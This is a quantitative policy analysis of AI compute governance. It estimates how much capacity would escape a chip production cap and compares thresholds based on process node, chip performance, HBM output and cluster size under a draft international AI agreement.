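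Leakage is higher for inference than for training. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 chips have the combined memory bandwidth of about 21 million H100s. If we scale that up to include other makers, half a year's output would have the bandwidth of about 15 million H100s. The middle estimate of the leakage rate for inference is then 16%, with a range from 1% to 39%.

Bandwidth probably overstates the substitutes' inference capacity, though. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the whole stock and the older chips ran no faster than before, each new H100-equivalent provided 2.25 times as much of this capacity as an old one. Applying that ratio to the chips the cap removes would lower the 16% to 7%.

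### Three caps

| Cap | Capacity removed | Training leakage, low | Training leakage, middle | Training leakage, high | Inference rate, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 2026 output, first year | 16.5 million | 0.06 million (0.4%) | 0.9 million (6%) | 3.1 million (19%) | 16% |
| Freeze on new production, first year | 33 million | 0.06 million (0.2%) | 1.5 million (4%) | 5.0 million (15%) | 13% |
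| Half of 2026 output, after five years | 83 million | 1.8 million (2%) | 14 million (17%) | 35 million (42%) | 32% |

The freeze would release twice as many wafers, so the middle and high cases double the number of extra workstation cards. The other sources stay the same because players have a limited number of cards to sell and Huawei cannot expand much in a year.

Every AI chip in the world would then be uncovered capacity. World capacity would grow only through leakage and China's own output, but a leading AI company's capacity might keep growing by other means. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world total, by the same estimate. If those two companies outbid other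 users until their share rose from 20% to 80%, their capacity would quadruple without any new chips, and none of the increase would count as leakage. Five cloud companies own 71% of the capacity, by Epoch AI's count, so a few large contracts could move much of it.

**The five-year cap** leaks far more because the large stock of 2026 has time to age. Without a cap, about 32 million of the 54 million H100-equivalents would still be in use after five years at the normal retirement rate. Keeping every working chip would add another 10 million, which is 70% of the middle estimate. That gain depends almost entirely on how many chips fail, ranging from 1.8 million at a 9% annual failure rate to 17 million at 2%.

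The rest of the five-year estimate comes mostly from 3 million extra workstation cards a year and from Chinese accelerators. The middle case adds half a million H100-equivalents a year to Chinese output from 2028, the amount that a larger share of CXMT's wafers would allow. The high case adds 2 million in each of the five years, a fifth of what Epoch AI's tenfold smuggling scenario would add in 2028. The calculation leaves out retirements of chips made after the cap begins.

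All these rates assume that output would stay at its 2026 level without the cap, but output has been growing fast. If Nvidia's output rose to 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028, as Epoch AI expects, other makers kept pace, and growth then stopped, the five-year cap would remove about 560 million H100-equivalents. The same 14 million of leakage would be less than 3% of that. A shortage that severe would draw in more substitutes, but they would have to grow almost sevenfold to bring the rate back to 17%.

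### Small leaks and frontier training runs

At 40% utilization, 880,000 H100-equivalents working as one cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three days. Huawei's chips will be spread among hundreds of customers, but a developer could perform the same computation in 90 days with only about 4% of that capacity.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, made the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models used much less and that the company now recommends regulating large developers' models starting at 10<sup>25</sup>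 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

| Training run | FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of middle first-year leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposed threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 0.4% |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 4% |
| Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 160,000 | 18% |
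| A guess at Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 490,000 | 53% |

Even the low estimate of 60,000 H100-equivalents is enough in theory for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But these would be old chips in many data centres and gaming cards from thousands of players, which would be hard to assemble quietly into one cluster. Extra Ascends or workstation cards would be easier to concentrate because one large customer could order them.

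The existing stock is easier still, because much of it is already in large clusters. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic stopped renting from SpaceX could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two months. The 9,600 used A100s that a vendor listed for $60 million could do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over three months. About 10% of the capacity installed since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that share applied at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 60 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

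backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A, for example, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If the necessary clusters are smaller than its planners thought, more of them could escape notice.

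Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, and that the strongest ones could still have used more compute. The last row of the table gives Nesov's guess for the next large model. Nesov also argued that the danger depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching the model would still take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

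A final training run also uses only a small part of a leading developer's compute. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 200 times 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, and OpenAI needs them for experiments and serving users as well as training. Someone with 32,000 H100-equivalents could follow a known recipe but would have trouble discovering a new one. Published methods would remove much of that difficulty, so Plan A's openness matters here.

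### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

The hardware calculations, the training experiments and China's purchases all suggest more leakage in inference than in training. The H20 replaced 22% of the arithmetic speed that China lost and 173% of the memory bandwidth. The gap is smaller in the first-year count, at 6% of arithmetic speed and 16% of bandwidth, because most of that count comes from extra workstation cards, which have less bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than an H20.

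For a cap at half of 2026 output, the timber formula gives a leakage rate of 28%, compared with 6% in the count. The formula's result uses a φ of about 0.3, since the cap removes 16.5 million H100-equivalents while 54 million stay in use, and middle values for the other parameters. The two estimates agree only if the supply elasticity is about 0.1 instead of 1.

The A100 rental market suggested an elasticity of nearly 2, but much of that supply came from idle chips, and few of those are left. The lower elasticity therefore seems more realistic for the first year, unless Nvidia can redesign its products to avoid the cap. It did so with the H20, and the resulting 22% is close to the high case here, in which all the freed wafers become workstation cards.

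Estimates of Chinese production differ too. CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026 (an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100). CNAS averaged a SemiAnalysis forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with a Bloomberg figure of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 faster chips. Neither included the 950PR, and this omission accounts for much of the difference from Epoch AI's total. Using the CNAS estimate would cut uncovered capacity by about 700,000 H100-equivalents but would barely change the leakage.

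Evidence on demand for weak hardware is mixed. Chinese operators left gaming cards idle in early 2025, when customers wanted better clusters. But Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continued under a cap, few usable cards would stay idle, and the 70% usage assumed for gaming cards and desktops could be too low.

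## Drawing the line by process node

A cap on chips made at five nanometres or below would cover new gaming cards, new Apple desktops and the new workstation cards that account for most of the middle estimate for first-year training leakage. It would not cover Huawei's Ascends, which SMIC makes at seven nanometres, or any accelerator that a company chose to make on an older process. Moving the line to an older node would cover those chips, but also more of the chips in phones, cars and household appliances.

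### Factories and equipment

OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,326 chip factories in production worldwide, only 48 of which can make logic chips below 20 nanometres. Nearly all of the 48 make nothing else. Another 244 can make logic chips at 20 nanometres and above, and about three-quarters of those also make other products, such as power or analog chips.

A factory's equipment also indicates roughly what it can make. According to the OECD, a factory needs EUV machines to make chips below six nanometres. Below 22 nanometres, it has to build non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface like fins. At 40 nanometres and below, it needs immersion lithography, a form of DUV printing with water between the lens and the wafer.

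A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, always knows which process node it is using but may not know how fast the finished chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US foundry rule, notes that contracts can forbid a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and that the file may not be enough to determine the chip's speed anyway.

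### What a node name measures

Until the mid-1990s, the name of a node matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. The two then drifted apart. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, notes that Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates and fins 8 nanometres wide. Today companies choose the names largely for marketing:

- Intel's "10-nanometre" process packs about 101 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC's "7-nanometre" process about 91 million, according to PC Gamer's *Intel 10nm isn't bigger than AMD 7nm, you're just measuring wrong*.
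- TSMC and Samsung both let customers describe a five-nanometre process as four-nanometre, as Gwennap, in *Nanometer Nonsense*, complains.
- Nvidia's V100, a "12-nanometre" chip, has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre. Its 16-nanometre predecessor, the P100, had 25 million.

A rule based on process names gives companies a reason to rename their processes. The first US controls on memory factories, in 2022, applied to processes of 18 nanometres or less. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that a 2023 change in how the figure was calculated put the Chinese memory maker CXMT outside the limit, although its process had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

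Physical measures are harder to evade, but regulators can still get them wrong. In December 2024 the US government replaced the 18-nanometre limit with limits on memory cell area and bits per square millimetre, using values from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later it had to widen both limits to cover real 18-nanometre memory, which was less dense than the theoretical process in the roadmap.

Transistor density has a similar problem for logic chips, because it depends on which circuits an inspector measures. Moore gives 286 million transistors per square millimetre for a block of on-chip memory made on TSMC's five-nanometre process. The H100, made on a version of the same process, averages 98 million across the whole die. A rule could specify a standard test circuit, or it could use the smallest spacing between gates and between wires. Moore gives these distances as 48 and 36 nanometres for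 a five-nanometre process, and an inspector could check them on a finished chip with an electron microscope.

### One H100 on older nodes

The H100 does 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, as much as 3.2 A100s (312 trillion each) or 7.9 V100s (125 trillion each). All three chips have dies of 814 to 826 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, so matching an H100 with A100s takes about three times as much silicon.

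The last two rows of the table describe hypothetical chips with the same die area and work per transistor as the V100. The 16-nanometre chip has 25 million transistors per square millimetre and the 28-nanometre chip has 13 million, about the densities of Nvidia's own chips on those nodes. The 16-nanometre chip is assumed to use 10% more energy per operation than the V100, and the 28-nanometre chip twice as much as the 16-nanometre one.

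| Node | Chip | Chips per H100 | Power, chips only (kW) | Silicon (mm²) | Silicon with the H100's output per transistor (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm class | H100 | 1 | 0.7 | 810 | 810 |
| 7 nm | A100 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2,600 | 1,200 |
| 12 nm | V100 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 6,500 | 3,100 |
| 16 nm | Imaginary | 8.2 | 2.6 | 6,700 | 3,200 |
| 28 nm | Imaginary | 15.8 | 5.2 | 12,900 | 6,200 |

Google's TPU v3, a real 16-nanometre accelerator, reached 123 trillion FLOP/s, close to the 121 trillion that these assumptions give. But it drew up to 450 watts, more than the estimate of about 320, so the power figures for the hypothetical chips may be too low.

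The last column matters because the A100 and V100 are old designs as well as products of old nodes. The H100 does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the A100, but its transistors are only 1.5 times as dense. Each transistor also does twice as much work, partly because of a faster clock and partly because of better design. A company making a new chip at seven nanometres could still use the design improvements. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, needs about 1,700 square millimetres of silicon to match an H100, compared with 2,600 for the A100.

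Better design saved Huawei little power, though. Matching an H100 takes about 1.9 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, with either Ascend 910Cs or A100s. If an operator's power supply is fixed, the node therefore limits how much computing it can do, however many chips it adds. On the same power, the 28-nanometre chips would do 13% as much arithmetic as H100s and 8% as much as B200s.

### Four candidate lines

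Each row of this table lists what a line would catch in addition to the rows above it.

| Line | AI hardware | Everyday products | Logic factories covered | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | H100, B200, RTX 4090 and 5090 | Leading phones, recent laptops | A few, nearly all run by TSMC, Samsung and Intel | A100, Ascend |
| 7 nm | A100, Ascend 910C | Cheaper phones, game consoles | Some of the 48 | RTX 3090 (8 nm), V100 |
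| 14–16 nm | RTX 3090, V100, TPU v3 | Older PC processors, some driver-assistance computers | All 48 | 28 nm chips |
| 28 nm | Google's first TPU | Microcontrollers in cars and appliances | The 48 and some of the other 244 | 40 nm chips |

A five-nanometre line would be the easiest to enforce. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names only TSMC, Intel and Samsung as competitors at two nanometres. But a five-nanometre line would exempt the main Chinese accelerators and any new chips with modern designs that TSMC made at seven nanometres. A seven-nanometre line would cover both groups of chips, as long as it used a physical measure that SMIC's process meets.

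All four lines cover far more production than AI chips need. If a wafer yields 50 working dies of the H100's size, making all 34 million H100-equivalents of 2026 as H100s would take about 56,000 wafers a month. TSMC is aiming for three times that on its three-nanometre process alone, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). The industry association SEMI put world capacity at seven nanometres and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, and forecast that it would pass 1 million in 2026 and reach 1.4 million in 2028 (SemiMedia, 2025). A limit on all wafers at these nodes would mostly restrict chips for phones and computers. A node line makes more sense for deciding which factories to inspect and which chips to examine further.

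Capacity just outside a line is also large. The OECD's 48 factories average 72,000 eight-inch wafers a month. Their combined capacity equals about 1.5 million of the larger 12-inch wafers used for AI chips, so roughly half a million a month must come from processes between 7 and 20 nanometres. The next table shows how many wafers would be needed to replace the 16.5 million H100-equivalents removed by a cap at half of 2026 output, assuming 50 working dies per wafer at every node.

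| Node of the replacement | H100-equivalents a year from 10,000 wafers a month | Wafers a month to replace 16.5 million | Power, chips only (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (A100) | 1.9 million | 87,000 | 21 |
| 12 nm (V100) | 760,000 | 220,000 | 39 |
| 28 nm (imaginary) | 380,000 | 430,000 | 86 |

Factories could in principle supply 220,000 wafers a month at 12 to 16 nanometres, which is less than half of the capacity at those nodes. Electricity would run out before wafers did, as the same computing capacity in H100s would draw 12 gigawatts. The replacements would also need memory, packaging and customers willing to redesign their software around slower chips.

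Running costs are a further obstacle at 28 nanometres. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost comparison, electricity and hosting alone would come to $1.56 an hour for each H100-equivalent, while an H100 costs $1.17 an hour in total. Commercial buyers would have little interest in 28-nanometre chips unless a cap made the H100 much more expensive.

### The draft agreement and the US foundry rule

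The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a 28-nanometre line to define which chips count as "advanced". The Executive Council's cap would apply only to AI chips, a subset of these, so the line by itself would not limit the production of advanced chips.

Read literally, the definition includes memory as well as logic, since it covers all integrated circuits. Most of the world's ordinary memory and flash storage comes from processes between 6 and 22 nanometres, and the OECD counts 79 factories that can make them. Covering memory factories would help a government that wanted to track HBM, but it would add many inspections that mainly concerned phone storage.

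The US foundry rule of January 2025 uses a narrower line. The government wrote it because customers had been misrepresenting their chips to foundries. The rule told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at "16/14 nanometres" or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a controlled data-centre chip. The mention of non-planar transistors adds a physical test to the name. A company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

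- **A trusted designer vouches for the chip's performance.** The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could qualify if they gave the foundry information to pass on to the government.
- **The foundry packages the chip** outside China and other restricted countries, and certifies that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
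- **An approved packaging company** certifies the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. To estimate the count, a company multiplies the area of each die made at 16/14 nanometres or below by the transistor density of its node, then adds the results for all such dies in the package. Counting them together stops a customer from getting around the limit by ordering several smaller dies and having another firm combine them.

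The test is easy to apply, but 30 billion transistors is a generous limit. A chip with that many transistors and the H100's output per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the export limit of 4,800. Passing the test would remove the foundry's reason to suspect such a chip, though exporting it would still require a licence.

Almost no chips made at older nodes would fail the transistor test. The largest die a lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimetres, holds roughly 21 billion transistors at 16 nanometres and 11 billion at 28. The V100, with 21 billion, would pass. If the draft agreement adopted the same test with its 28-nanometre line, every single-die chip made at 16 to 28 nanometres would pass too.

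### How strict the line should be

A strict line is easiest to justify if a government fears a secret training run. Someone hiding a run may accept electricity bills that a business would not, and one run needs few wafers. The draft agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This table shows what a 90-day run of that size would take at 40% utilization.

| Chip | Chips | Wafers | Power, chips only (MW) |
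|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 320 | 6 | 0.2 |
| A100 | 1,000 | 21 | 0.4 |
| V100 | 2,600 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Imaginary 28 nm chip | 5,100 | 100 | 1.7 |

A factory that makes tens of thousands of wafers a month could easily lose track of 100, or falsely claim that it had. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, every figure would be 100 times larger. At 28 nanometres, that means more than 500,000 chips and about 170 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. Both calculations understate the difficulty of using old nodes, because keeping thousands of slow chips at 40% utilization would be hard, and somebody would first have to design the chip and write software for it.

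Another argument for drawing the line at 28 nanometres is that a factory running that process could be converted to make more advanced chips. SMIC makes seven-nanometre chips with the same kind of immersion machine used at 28 nanometres. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories connected by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One was under US restrictions for making advanced chips, while the other could import equipment because it officially ran only older processes. Inspectors who visited only seven-nanometre factories would miss the second one.

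The burden on ordinary electronics would be considerable, however. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the US trade group's response to the foundry rule, lists problems that arose even at 16 nanometres. Packaging companies had to certify a finished chip before they had received it. The rule was also unclear about whether to count dummy transistors, which serve only to keep the chip's surface even.

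The association asked the government to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and prototype wafers shared by several customers. As a fallback, it suggested exempting up to 600 dies per customer in each batch. If each die were as fast as an A100, 600 of them would equal 190 H100s, more than half of what the run in the table needs. The 10-billion-transistor exemption seems safer for leading-edge chips, since a chip of that size with the H100's output per transistor would be an eighth as fast as an H100.

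Drawing the line at 28 nanometres would extend such paperwork to many more companies, some of which already face tighter supply. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that orders for televisions and computers have tightened supply on some older processes. TSMC plans to reduce its older 12-inch capacity over one to three years, according to I-Connect007, although customers for its advanced chips still need chips made on older processes to manage their servers.

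Inspection would also depend heavily on China, which has the most capacity for logic chips at 20 nanometres and above. It plans to add three times as much as the other leading producers combined, and the OECD thinks its own data probably understate China's current capacity.

A line at 14 to 16 nanometres looks strict enough to slow the overall growth of AI computing, because power and running costs would make 28-nanometre chips a poor substitute. A government worried about secret training runs has reason to set the line at 28 nanometres, but it could exempt most electronics by also considering die size. Microcontrollers are small, while an efficient training chip at 28 nanometres would need a very large die. Factories could report only orders for dies above, say, 400 square millimetres, plus any unusually large order for smaller dies that a customer might link together.

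## Drawing the line by chip performance, memory or cluster size

A limit based on process node also covers phone and car chips, because they are made in the same factories as AI accelerators. A government could aim more narrowly by limiting chip speed, fast memory, where owners may run gaming cards, or how many chips they may keep together without monitoring. Limits on speed and memory apply to new production, while rules on location and cluster size don't restrict production but can cover chips that already exist.

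### Performance per chip

A cap that counted every new chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the US export limit since 2023, would cover Huawei's Ascends, the RTX 5090 (about 6,700) and the RTX PRO 6000 (about 8,100). It would miss the H20, Apple's desktops and the RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card that complies with the export rules. Extra RTX PRO 5500s make up more than half of the middle estimate for first-year training leakage, so this threshold would hardly reduce it.

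A TPP limit low enough to cover the best desktops would also cover new gaming cards no faster than the RTX 3090, which came out in 2020. The M5 Ultra, a desktop chip, has a TPP of roughly 1,900, while the RTX 3090's is about 2,300.

Chip designers can exploit almost any technical definition. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified no definition that was robust enough. It recommended that the US government keep judging chips by whether their makers had designed or marketed them for data centres until someone found a better test.

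Designing chips to fit under a line is useful only if the number of chips allowed below it is unlimited. A cap could instead apply to the combined TPP of all new chips above a low minimum. Plan A limits total capacity, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, gives the American figure for 2032 as 5 billion H100-equivalents.

Such a rule would raise the price of gaming cards. At the prices used earlier, a B200 sells for about $19,300 per H100-equivalent of TPP. An RTX 5090 lists for about $2,000 but would use up 0.42 of an H100-equivalent of the quota, so it would have to sell for about $8,200 to bring in as much per unit of quota, ignoring manufacturing costs. If the cap doubled the price of a B200, that $8,200 would double too. With a separate quota, consumer cards wouldn't compete with the B200 for quota, but AI companies could still outbid gamers for the cards.

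### Memory bandwidth and HBM output

HBM is an attractive control point because two or three companies dominate its production. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that warns against building superintelligence, lists HBM factories among the first places to monitor. According to the site, limiting HBM output would have little effect on other products because phones and ordinary computers do not use it.

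An HBM limit would restrict new accelerators made on any process node, including the H20, the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950DT. It would not cover gaming cards, workstation cards, desktops or the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the Ascends expected in 2026.

A quota in gigabytes would also restrict inference more than pretraining. With 100 million gigabytes of HBM, Nvidia could make 1.25 million H100s. If it gave each chip half as much memory, it could make 2.5 million, with twice the total arithmetic speed but the same total bandwidth. Decode would gain little, but a large pretraining run could use most of the extra speed.

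A limit on memory bandwidth per chip could cover hardware without HBM. A limit of 1.5 terabytes per second would cover the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 (both 1.8) and the Ascend 950PR (1.6), but not the RTX 4090 (1.0) or the M5 Ultra (1.2). Makers could respond by selling chips just below the limit. Two such chips would together do about as much decoding as one chip with twice the bandwidth, provided each can hold the whole model.

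### A ban on consumer cards in data centres

Nvidia's driver licence already forbids running gaming cards in data centres, but Chinese operators have done so. IAPS suggested that manufacturers void the warranties of cards used this way, withhold software updates from them, and scrutinise distributors more closely. It estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third.

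IAPS made that estimate when high-end gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips. Measured per dollar at the November price, an RTX 5090 offers only about a quarter more TPP than a B200 and nearly 40% less peak training speed.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would do little to reduce leakage, because gaming cards account for only 80,000 of the 920,000 H100-equivalents in the middle first-year estimate for training. The ban also wouldn't cover people who contribute cards from home, as volunteers did for Pluralis-8B, or companies that buy workstation cards. Gamers would be unaffected, but universities and small firms with gaming cards in their server rooms would have to buy more expensive hardware.

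### The draft agreement's 16-chip limit

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI computation, including graphics processors, and possibly other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for it. An annex would have to specify the details. According to the commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft relies on the total capacity of a group of chips.

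A "covered chip cluster" is any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have. Chips count as one group if they meet any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They work on a job together over any network.

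Governments would have to ensure that every covered cluster is in a declared, monitored facility. The memory limit was added later. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced it in April as a way to make secret training across many small sites harder.

The number 16 follows from the draft's training limits. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so at 50% utilization, which the commentary calls realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform:

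16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

At that speed, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes two years. The table applies the same formula to other cluster sizes.

| H100s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (needs approval above this) | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (limit for further training of existing models) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
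| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

Two years is long enough to discourage most people from training a prohibited new model on unmonitored chips. The limit gives less protection against changes to existing models, because an unmonitored cluster could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in under three months.

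Most substitutes reach the memory limit well before the speed limit. The next table gives capacity in TPP, as the draft does, except in the last column, which gives actual training speed.

| Hardware | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit | Training speed of the smallest covered group (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| A100 | 51 | 17 | 5.4 |
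| H20 | 107 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 | 8.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 | 8.1 |
| RTX 4090 with 48GB | 48 | 27 | 4.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 | 7.1 |
| M5 Ultra desktop, 256GB | 132 | 6 | 0.7 |

The memory limit could therefore reach some harmless machines. The four Macs that Apple lent Geerling have only about a ninth of one H100's arithmetic speed, but their combined 1.5 terabytes of memory would make them a covered cluster if a desktop's shared memory counts as accelerator memory, which the draft does not specify. The draft also treats chips in the same place as a group, so on a literal reading, a gaming café with 38 RTX 5090s would have to register. An annex could exempt machines that people use separately.

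### Is 16 too low?

One critic of the draft compared the limit with the largest known training run, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match it. The critic thought a 50-year delay would be enough and proposed a limit of 64 H100s, which allows for a tenfold improvement in training methods.

A member of the drafting team replied that the relevant threshold was 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the ban begins, and that 8-bit training doubles the chips' speed. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would cross the threshold in six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes the low threshold to uncertainty about how much computing a dangerous model needs.

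Better training methods are the strongest reason for a low limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, in under six years 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP achieves now. The draft would restrict research to slow these improvements, and a limit of 64 would depend more on those restrictions working than a lower limit would.

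If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* defends an even lower limit of about eight H100s per person. It accepts that some people would lose interesting projects, but considers this a minor loss because a limit that is too high could kill everyone. That reasoning would justify almost any limit, however low. Enforcement is a reason to set the limit higher, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

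### Do the controls reach gaming computers?

Nvidia raised this objection in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration proposed limits on AI chip exports to most of the world. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, said the rules would control "technology that is already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips*. The government denied that the rules would limit access to gaming chips. The rules also exempted orders equivalent to up to 1,700 advanced graphics processors, so a gamer's purchases would fall well below the limit.

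Supporters of the draft agreement have been more willing to concede the point. Readers objected that an early version exaggerated the gap between an H100 and ordinary computers by comparing the H100 with consumer CPUs instead of graphics cards. A contributor to that version replied that the personal graphics cards Nvidia markets for AI are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips and would probably count as AI chips. A factor of three is about right even for gaming cards, since an RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's TPP and an RTX 5090 has 42%.

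People could still own a card that counted as an AI chip. They could keep up to 37 RTX 5090s together without monitoring, which would cost about $244,000 at the November price. But the definition also determines which chips a production cap limits, so including gaming cards could make them scarce even for people who want only one. Plan A avoids this by not restricting consumer hardware for now. If it later needed production quotas on consumer chips, they could exempt chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI, according to Astral Codex Ten.

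### Why a cluster limit suits training better than inference

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run the finished model, as Barnett points out. The largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, so a group of chips with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold one without being monitored. A company could also serve customers from hundreds of small sites. The draft allows this because it treats existing models as safe to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett argues, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which might be too difficult.

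Regulators could also limit the links between chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes building a cap on the number of connections or on bandwidth into the chips. This would restrict new accelerators but make little difference to gaming cards, whose links are already slow. According to the same paper, the limit would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

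### Old chips in monitored sites

The draft would require governments to find all covered clusters and move them to declared facilities within 120 days, though its staged plan allows two years for the smallest. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

Old chips would still replace new ones for running existing models, but inspectors would stop prohibited training, so buyers would have less reason to seek substitutes for large training runs. The draft also forbids owners to salvage parts from broken AI chips without permission, which would reduce leakage by making old servers harder to keep running.

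Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than chips already sold. Even if only 1% of the existing stock of roughly 54 million H100-equivalents escaped monitoring, those chips could in principle run about 17 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that capacity would be easier to spot if it used older chips, because it would draw about 19 megawatts with A100s and about 11 with H100s.

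### Which substitutes each line reaches

The node, speed, bandwidth and HBM lines in this table apply only to new production.

| Line | Older data-centre chips | Gaming cards | Workstation cards | Unified-memory desktops | Ascends | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre node | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, because it covers phones and computers |
| TPP of 4,800 per chip | No | Fastest only | RTX PRO 6000, but not RTX PRO 5500 | No | Yes | Scarcer top gaming cards |
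| Total TPP of all new chips | No | Yes | Yes | If the minimum is low enough | Yes | Much more expensive gaming cards |
| Bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second per chip | No | RTX 5090, but not RTX 4090 | RTX PRO 6000 | No | Yes | Scarcer top gaming cards |
| HBM output | No | No | No | No | 910C and 950DT, but not 950PR | Almost none |
| No consumer cards in data centres | No | In data centres only | No | No | No | Falls on small firms and universities |
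| Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | For large training runs | For large training runs | For large training runs | For large training runs | For large training runs | Registration for some offices and laboratories |
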